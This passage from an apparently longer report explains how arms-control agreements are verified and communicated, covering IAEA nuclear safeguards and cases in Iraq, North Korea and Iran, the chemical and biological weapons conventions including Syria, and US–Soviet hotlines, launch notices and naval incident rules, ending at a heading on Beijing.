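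The IAEA has the longest experience of checking such an industry. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member without nuclear weapons must accept the Agency's checks, called safeguards, on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* shows that safeguards also apply in the five recognised nuclear powers, which let the Agency check selected civilian facilities, and in India, Israel and Pakistan, where the agreements cover only particular items.

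### Keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A government sends the Agency the design of each nuclear plant and regular accounts of the material in it. Inspectors compare these accounts with the plant's own records, then count, weigh and sample the material. They also put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. If a seal is intact and the camera shows no movement, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. The Agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

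To decide how closely and how often to inspect, the Agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The last column gives the Agency's traditional timeliness goals, the longest it wants to leave between checks.

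| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

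These figures leave little margin. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and a state with metal in stock could finish its bomb parts between two monthly inspections. But the conversion times apply only to a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs, which few would have done.

At a power reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, and none should be missing. Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder because every measurement is slightly wrong. For these, the Agency calculates the "material unaccounted for":

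unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant makes plutonium fuel and measures each of these totals with a standard error of 0.5 per cent:

| | Plutonium (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | 1.0 |
| Receipts | 800 | 4.0 |
| Shipments | 750 | 3.75 |
| Closing stock | 247 | 1.24 |

The unaccounted material is 200 + 800 − 750 − 247 = 3 kg. If the four errors are independent, their combined standard error is √(1.0² + 4.0² + 3.75² + 1.24²), or about 5.7 kg. A gap of 3 kg is well within this error, so it doesn't prove that any material is missing.

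If the Agency accepts a false alarm in one year out of 20, it must set its alarm threshold at 1.645 × 5.7 kg, or about 9.4 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm only about 40 per cent of the time. Cutting the measurement error to 0.2 per cent would raise that chance to about 97 per cent.

At larger plants, more accurate measurement is not enough to rule out diversion. At a plant that takes in and ships out 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, even measurement errors of 0.2 per cent combine to about 23 kg, nearly three significant quantities. Inspectors can draw up balances more often, which helps against a sudden theft, but a state could still take a little at a time. The glossary lists other ways to hide a diversion, such as using dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors use seals and cameras partly to detect diversions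 that the material balances would miss.

### Iraq: the buildings next door

These checks test whether a declaration is correct, but they do much less to show whether it is complete, and Iraq exploited this weakness. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors normally went to agreed points in declared facilities and had no routine right to inspect those other buildings.

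Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and foreign intelligence services told them where to look. In June the inspectors tried to enter a military base near Fallujah and photographed trucks leaving with large magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes. Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned them, so few people in the 1980s were watching for other countries building them.

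Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had also started a crash programme to extract bomb material from its safeguarded reactor fuel. The Gulf War stopped the work. Safeguards might have caught that part of the plan, but probably only at the next inspection.

### North Korea: the right to ask

The standard agreement already allowed the Agency to request a "special inspection" of a suspicious place if the state's explanations and routine visits didn't give it enough information. The Agency tried this in North Korea, whose safeguards agreement entered into force in 1992.

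North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, beginning in 1989, so it might have had much more than it declared. The amount of americium in separated plutonium shows when the separation took place, because separation removes americium, which then builds up again as a plutonium isotope with a half-life of about 14 years decays. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear site.

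In February 1993 the Agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of the two stores. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. The Board of Governors gave it a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider.

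North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production and postponed the disputed inspection until builders had made substantial progress on two new reactors, which they never did. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, using tiny samples, but they could not force North Korea to allow the inspection.

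South Africa shows how much inspections depended on the government concerned. After giving up its small nuclear arsenal, it let the Agency go anywhere at any time, according to Mayhew and colleagues, and inspectors could reconstruct the programme's history. They did this in the same years and with much the same instruments as elsewhere.

### What the 1997 protocol added

The cases of Iraq and North Korea prompted the Agency's members to strengthen safeguards. The Agency could take some measures under its existing powers, such as collecting environmental samples at declared plants. Others needed new legal authority, which the Board approved in 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol.

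A state that adopts the protocol must declare its uranium mines, certain research, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. It must also report exports of specified equipment. Inspectors can visit the declared places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. Under these rules, Iraq would have run a much greater risk of being caught when it worked in buildings next door to the ones being inspected.

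Inspectors may also take swabs at undeclared locations. Enrichment plants and laboratories shed microscopic particles that are hard to clean away, and their isotopes show how the uranium was processed. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples at several undeclared sites in Iran and found uranium particles that the country could not credibly explain.

If all the evidence is consistent, the Agency can draw what it calls a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It can then reduce some routine inspections, which gives states a practical reason to be open. The protocol's weakness is that it is voluntary. More than 140 states have adopted it, but those that cause the most concern can stay out or stop applying it. The protocol also allows the host to restrict access to protect commercial secrets, and it doesn't give inspectors unrestricted access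 to the country.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran applied the protocol provisionally under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers. It stopped in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the deal. It also stopped complying with a rule that requires states to submit a new plant's design as soon as they decide to build it. The older rule, which Iran prefers, normally requires the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

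On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Iran told the Agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the strikes on 22 June. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes began, Iran told the Agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and promised to explain them later.

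The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo. By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had missed, according to an IAEA statement (2025). Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another critical resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then the only reported inspections have been at the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

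The bombed sites held the most important material, uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), its report of 4 June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium when the strikes began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. At 60 per cent, the full stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran stored the uranium as a gas compound, so the conversion time is estimated at one to three weeks, though the strikes must have destroyed some of the equipment that this estimate assumes.

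The Agency should check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not seen Iran's stock for 17 months. Commercial satellite pictures had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the material, but they did not show what the vehicles carried.

The Agency's newest report, sent to its members on 13 November 2026, records almost no progress. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the Agency still doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Iran also complained about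 an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the Agency to keep what it learned confidential.

Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, and an inspector's report on the location of its enriched uranium would interest a military planner. But Iran's safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it suspend inspections under threat, and the Agency rejects the argument that a threat justifies doing so. Inspectors could also have gone back to the undamaged research reactors and laboratories without revealing where the enriched uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany cite the director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors from the bombed plants.

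The Board was slow to respond. It must report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it put this off at five meetings to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report Iran on 10 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that China and Russia, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against.

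Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access either. In June 2026 Grossi said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran required Iran to admit inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all the enriched uranium. They know almost to the kilogram how much Iran had before the strikes, but some containers may have burst or lie under rubble. If inspectors can find and measure only 400 kg, they will have to decide whether the strikes scattered the other 40 kg or Iran moved it. That 40 kg would contain about 24 kg of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity.

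### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, applies a similar design to a much larger industry. Its members must declare any chemical weapons they hold and destroy them under inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023.

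The convention also has to stop governments from making new weapons in civilian factories. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

| Schedule | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin and mustard gas, with almost no civilian use | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical or protective purposes |
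| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Inspections of plants that handle more than 10 tonnes a year, on 48 hours' notice |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | Inspections of plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year, on 120 hours' notice |

The OPCW has typically carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year. Inspectors check that a plant looks and runs as its owner declared, and that it isn't making anything on Schedule 1. They don't try to account for every kilogram, because a measurement error of 0.5 per cent at a plant making 100,000 tonnes of a chemical is 500 tonnes, enough for a large arsenal. A visit to a Schedule 3 plant lasts no more than a day.

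The Chemical Weapons Convention covers undeclared sites through the strongest challenge inspections in any global treaty. A member that suspects another of a violation can demand an inspection anywhere on that country's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting for the inspection, the opposite of its effect under the nuclear test ban. The host must let inspectors through the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The host may cover equipment and papers, but must then try to resolve the suspicion in some other way.

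No government has requested a challenge inspection in the almost 30 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. A country that asks for one may have to reveal how its spies found the site, and it risks a demand to inspect its own plants in return. The host also has more than four days to remove evidence. If inspectors then found nothing, the suspect would appear innocent and the procedure would look weak. Some diplomats argue that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating. That may be true, but it probably deters less than it once did, because the procedure has gone unused for so long.

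Article X of the convention also gives members the right to request and receive help from the OPCW, including protective equipment, medicines and advice, if they are attacked or threatened with chemical weapons. The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours of a request and normally report within another 72. The Council then has 24 hours to meet, and can order further help by a simple majority. If there are already victims and the facts are clear enough, the Director-General can send emergency aid immediately. Each member must contribute in advance, either with money or by promising specific help.

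### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria was not a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither its inspections nor its assistance applied. UN investigators were already in Damascus to look into earlier reports of chemical attacks, and they confirmed the use of sarin within weeks.

After the United States threatened air strikes, it agreed with Russia that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried the stock out by June 2014, during a civil war, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous part at sea. The removal owed more to the threat of force and to Russian pressure on an ally than to the convention's ordinary procedures.

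Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists kept finding traces of undeclared chemicals, and the government repeatedly changed its account. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, partly because impurities in the sarin matched an ingredient from the stockpile that Syria had declared and given up for analysis.

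Its forces also dropped chlorine, which is on none of the three schedules because waterworks and factories everywhere need it. A government may own any amount of chlorine, and it becomes a chemical weapon only when someone intends to use it as one. No inventory could have prevented these attacks, and investigators could only establish afterwards what had happened.

Governments also disagreed about who should be allowed to assign blame for the attacks. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint investigation. The next year the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame itself, and its new team found the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks. In 2021 the members took away Syria's vote. None of this forced the Syrian government to correct its declaration. A correction became possible only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December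 2024 and the new authorities invited inspectors in. The OPCW said it had more than 100 further locations to inspect.

No government requested a challenge inspection during these years. The Executive Council had already given inspectors unusually broad access in Syria in 2013, so governments could reason that a challenge inspection was unnecessary. Article X did not help the victims either, because only a state can request assistance and the Syrian state was carrying out the attacks.

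### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no list of forbidden organisms. Each year its members can submit voluntary declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but in recent years only a little over half have done so.

The Soviet Union broke the convention on an enormous scale. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and repeated this when the United States asked for an explanation under Article V, the convention's consultation clause. The United States could do nothing more. President Yeltsin admitted the military cause in 1992.

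A state that isn't satisfied with consultation can complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Only Russia has done so, in October 2022, when it accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine and proposed a commission to investigate. Only China voted with Russia on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, most of them unconvinced by the evidence. The Council was probably right about this complaint, but a well-founded one against a permanent member would also fail, because that member could veto it. The one way around the Council is through the UN Secretary-General, who can investigate reports that someone has used biological or chemical weapons, as in Syria in 2013, though the team needs permission to enter the country.

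Under the biological convention, help for victims also depends on the Security Council. Article VII obliges members to assist a state that requests it, but only if the Council decides that a violation has exposed that state to danger. No state has ever invoked it. This condition is a particular problem with disease, because it may take months to show that an outbreak was deliberate. If cases double every three days, an outbreak grows about 25-fold in two weeks. Doctors and the World Health Organization would respond anyway, but Article VII adds little in the days when help matters most. The chemical convention lets the OPCW send aid before anyone has proved who was responsible.

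### Why the 2001 protocol failed

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 210 pages. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants, inspectors would have visited a random selection of them, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

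On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the whole approach. He said the protocol would not make the convention verifiable, while its visits would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks ended because they ran by consensus and few governments wanted a protocol without the United States. Another obstacle was that several countries, including Iran and China, wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments refused to accept.

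Some evidence supported the American technical argument. In 1999 and 2000, a Pentagon project called Bacchus built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial parts. The builders made a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium, and apparently nobody noticed. Inspectors who visited only declared laboratories would not have found the factory.

Visits to four Soviet institutes in January 1991 suggest that inspectors could have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide. American and British experts went there after a defector had described the work. Their hosts were evasive and had cleaned the laboratories, but the visitors saw equipment such as explosive test chambers and left convinced that the programme was offensive. Knowing where to look helped them a great deal. Mahley's objection was strong against the claim that the protocol would catch every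 cheat, but Tóth's draft could have been useful without doing that.

The members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 but was still meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). A scientific advisory body would be easier to agree on than inspections, since it would examine technologies rather than countries. But Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures must cover everything from AI-enabled risks to attacks on farming, which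 makes the task wider than in 2001.

The United States has also changed its stated position. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the country would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system. Such a system might find odd patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but people would still have to visit the laboratories.

### What physics and commerce explain

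Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to control. A bomb needs kilograms of them, they are radioactive, and making them requires large or specialised plants. They can therefore be tracked closely enough that a loss of 8 kg would be significant. Advocates of AI treaties see a similar bottleneck in advanced computer chips.

Chemical weapons are less dangerous per kilogram than biological ones, so an army needs tonnes of them, and making them takes particular ingredients that negotiators could list. Tracking ingredients and quantities does not work for bacteria, because they multiply. If they double every half hour, a milligram can in principle become a kilogram in ten hours, given a large enough tank and enough nutrients. A government can therefore destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards from a single vial. Many of the organisms also occur in nature, so a positive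 sample may have an innocent explanation.

Chemical and drug companies also had different interests. Chemical manufacturers helped to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported it, partly to distance themselves from poison gas. They also stood to lose business if their countries did not join, because the convention bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. Their secrets were fairly easy to protect, since inspectors can set their instruments to recognise only the listed chemicals. A drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, which a visitor could carry away on a swab. American drug makers opposed random visits, and they faced no similar trade ban that might have changed their minds.

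These differences explain why nobody has designed a biological inspectorate as reliable as the nuclear one, but not why the convention has no inspectorate at all. In 2001 many governments, including America's European allies, knew of the same difficulties with microbes and trade secrets and still wanted Tóth's protocol. Nuclear inspectors in North Korea and Iran also faced obstacles that weren't technical. They had working instruments and a legal right to use them, but both governments refused them entry, and the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about what to do next.

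## Hotlines and launch notices: communication between nuclear rivals

A government that keeps inspectors out may still want its rival to know that a missile launched from its territory is only a test. Since 1963 Washington and Moscow have signed a series of agreements for sending such messages.

### A teleprinter for emergencies

American and Soviet leaders wanted a direct line because they had trouble reaching each other during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, according to EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*. One of Khrushchev's letters took almost twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The Soviet ambassador sent his telegrams home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle.

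The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) provides a link "for use in time of emergency". Each government must keep its end working and promptly deliver messages from the other government's leader to its own leader. The memorandum does not define an emergency or require either government to send or answer messages. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*, the United States thought the link should generally be kept for crises that moved too fast for normal consultation.

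The hotline carried typed messages, although films show it as a red telephone. Each leader wrote in his own language and left the translation to the other side, so the Soviet Union supplied Washington with Russian teleprinters and received English ones. If the cable failed, operators could switch to a radio circuit. The embassies delivered the tapes that held the encryption keys. The two governments agreed to add satellite links in 1971 and fax machines in 1984. Operators test the line every hour with harmless texts, such as passages from Shakespeare.

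The hotline carried its first crisis messages on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, with no extension to the White House. An officer had to phone him to ask what to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. President Johnson replied about an hour after Kosygin's message arrived. Hourly tests over almost four years had shown that the line worked, but they had not covered relaying messages from the Pentagon to the president.

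The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The most useful may have been one Johnson sent on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 men. American carrier aircraft were heading for the ship, and Soviet vessels were watching the carriers. Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why, and Kosygin passed the explanation to Egypt.

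Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing in Syria. An American specialist checked the Russian text to confirm that it said "military", which would have been harder over the telephone. Johnson replied that Israel was about to stop, and ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria without telling Kosygin. The fighting ended that day, probably more because Israel had taken the ground it wanted than because of the messages. The hotline was more clearly useful earlier, when it let Washington explain the aircraft before Moscow had to guess their purpose.

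### Accidents, false alarms and missile tests

The hotline let leaders talk but did not require them to. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, requires each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each must also give immediate notice if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or if something seems to be interfering with those systems.

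Both duties apply only if the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and the country with the information judges whether it does, which gives it wide discretion to stay silent. On 9 November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported several American missiles. Neither government is known to have notified the other. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about the first incident after it had become public, and the Soviet government kept the second one secret for years. Officers recognised both errors within minutes, so either government could argue that no real risk had arisen. Each also had a good reason to keep quiet, since notifying its rival would have revealed that its own warning system was unreliable.

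The 1971 agreement also covers missile tests, but requires advance notice only if a missile will fly beyond the launching country's territory towards the other country. A Soviet test from European Russia to the Kamchatka peninsula stayed over Soviet territory, so it required no advance notice.

The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) closed this gap. It applies to every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), whatever its direction. The launching country must give at least 24 hours' notice, stating the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload will land.

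The notice gives only an approximate time and place. It stays valid for four days, counting from the stated date, and the launching country need not report a delay within that period or a cancellation. A notice for a Tuesday therefore covers any hour until the end of Friday. For a submarine, the launch area may be as large as a quarter of an ocean, which hides the submarine's exact position. The launching country also decides the size of the impact area. This imprecision does little harm, because a radar crew mainly needs to know that a single missile is due on roughly this path in the next few days.

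The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) created the two offices that exchange these notices. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. They opened on 1 April 1988 with a satellite link separate from the hotline. They exchange the notices that treaties require, and the agreement gives them no role in managing crises. Either side may also send extra messages as a gesture of goodwill. Staff from the two centres are supposed to meet at least once a year. As later treaties added their own notices, including the thousands exchanged under New START, the centres became the busiest official link between the two countries on nuclear weapons.

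### Ships and aircraft at close quarters

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other, sometimes collided, and practised attacks on each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 forbids ships to aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels or to shine searchlights at their bridges. Ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), each navy must also broadcast a warning three to five days before it does anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, and report collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations meet every year to review what went wrong.

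Under a U.S. Navy instruction, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an American captain who thinks a Russian ship has broken the rules reports it at once, with positions, speeds and the signals exchanged. The head of the navy can then raise it with the Russian attaché in talks that, according to the instruction, "are not diplomatic protests". A full report follows within 15 working days for use at the annual meeting. Video is the most convincing evidence, preferably with part of the captain's own ship in the picture for scale.

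In the spring of 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight Soviet violations of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The US Navy considered postponing the review meeting due in Moscow that May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer persuaded it not to. He argued that skipping the meeting might let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the meeting was the place to seek redress. The Americans went but declined the lavish social programme. When a Soviet delegation visited the United States the following year, its outings included a trip to a home and garden store in Virginia.

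John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". In return, the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was building a larger fleet to confront the Soviet navy, so he had little reason to overstate the agreement's success.

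Pedrozo (2012) goes further and credits the agreement with nearly eliminating unsafe behaviour between the two forces on the high seas for forty years. That is too generous for the later period, since Russian jets flew within about nine metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic in April 2016. The agreement also does not apply in territorial waters. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed, where the two countries disagreed about the right of passage. A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covers some of what the naval rules omit, such as accidental border crossings, hazardous lasers and interference with command networks.

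### More countries, looser promises

The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, extends launch notices to a much larger group of countries. Its members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, but the promise is political rather than legal, and the Code sets no minimum notice period. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), issued by 41 countries and published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, puts membership at 145. China and Pakistan have not joined.

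India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of surface-to-surface ballistic missile tests at least three days before a five-day launch window. A 2007 agreement requires each country to notify the other immediately of a nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout or lead to nuclear war.

| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Contents | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, left undefined | None for sending; prompt delivery | Whatever the leader writes | Direct link |
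| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Possible nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects on warning systems, if war could follow | Immediately | Not specified | Mainly the hotline |
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Missile launch beyond national territory towards the other party | In advance | Not specified | Risk reduction centres since 1988 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Planned action that endangers ships or aircraft | Usually 3–5 days ahead | Area to avoid; need not name the hazard | Broadcasts to sailors and pilots |
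| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Collision or other incident | Not specified | "Appropriate information" | Naval attachés |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Any ICBM or SLBM launch | At least 24 hours | Date, launch area, impact area | Risk reduction centres |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missile or space rocket launch | In advance | Type, launch window, launch area, direction | A contact point in Austria |
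| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile | 3 days before a 5-day window | Launch window and details of the test | Diplomatic channels |
| India–Pakistan, 2007 | Nuclear weapon accident that could spread fallout or start a war | Immediately | Information on the accident | Existing hotlines |

All of these arrangements rely on one country telling another what it knows. A more ambitious plan was for Russian and American officers to monitor the same missile-warning data together. The two countries tried this for about three weeks around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that the date change would make their computers malfunction. Russian officers sat beside American ones at an air force base in Colorado, where the data showed Russia firing short-range missiles into Chechnya. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow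 to share launch data as sensors detected it. The centre never opened, partly because the governments could not agree on who would pay taxes and who would be liable for damage.

### The Norwegian rocket: a notice that stopped at the ministry

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. On a Russian early-warning radar, it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Even one missile could cause alarm, because one feared form of surprise attack begins with a single warhead that explodes at high altitude and blinds the radars. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, well away from Russia, about 24 minutes after launch.

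Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch several weeks earlier. The 1988 agreement did not require this, since Norway was not a party and the rocket was not a ballistic missile. The notice reached the Russian government but not the radar operators.

Some specialists doubt that the episode came close to war. Russia was not in a crisis with the United States, and its officers soon saw that the rocket was flying away from their territory. But they had to rely on radar for reassurance that the launch notice should have given them weeks earlier.

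A joint centre might have helped, because American officers could have told their Russian colleagues at once that no submarine had fired. Regular exchanges of launch notices might also have helped. Staff who handle notices every week keep a list of people to call and notice when one of them fails to reply. A foreign ministry that receives an occasional letter from Norway probably does neither. But if the centre in Moscow acknowledges each notice and nobody checks that the radar crews have it, the two capitals can exchange messages for years without discovering the fault. Each government would also have to rehearse passing notices to its own radar crews.

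### The missile that India did not have to report

On the evening of 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile. It flew for just under seven minutes and crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the border. It killed nobody and carried no warhead, but Pakistani radar operators could not have known it was unarmed while it was in the air. Pakistan's armed forces announced the crash the next day. India admitted the launch only on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

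Neither agreement applied to the launch. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and India says the missile was conventional. The two armies' directors of military operations speak regularly and have a hotline, but India apparently did not use it.

A call could hardly have arrived before the missile, but it would have mattered in the hours afterwards, when Pakistani commanders were deciding whether the launch was deliberate and whether more would follow. Bloomberg reported at the time that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because the evidence pointed to a mistake. If that is right, Pakistani judgment prevented an exchange without any help from the agreements.

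The simplest fix would be to define the trigger by its effect. A rule covering any missile or military aircraft that accidentally crosses the border, whatever its type or payload, would have applied here. The American and Soviet negotiators of 1971 did something similar with the phrase "any other unexplained incident", although they limited it to possible nuclear detonations. Regular contact is a weaker remedy for this kind of failure, because the Indian and Pakistani officers already had a working line and knew each other's voices. They probably needed a standing order to call without waiting for ministers to agree on an explanation.

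### Calls to Beijing

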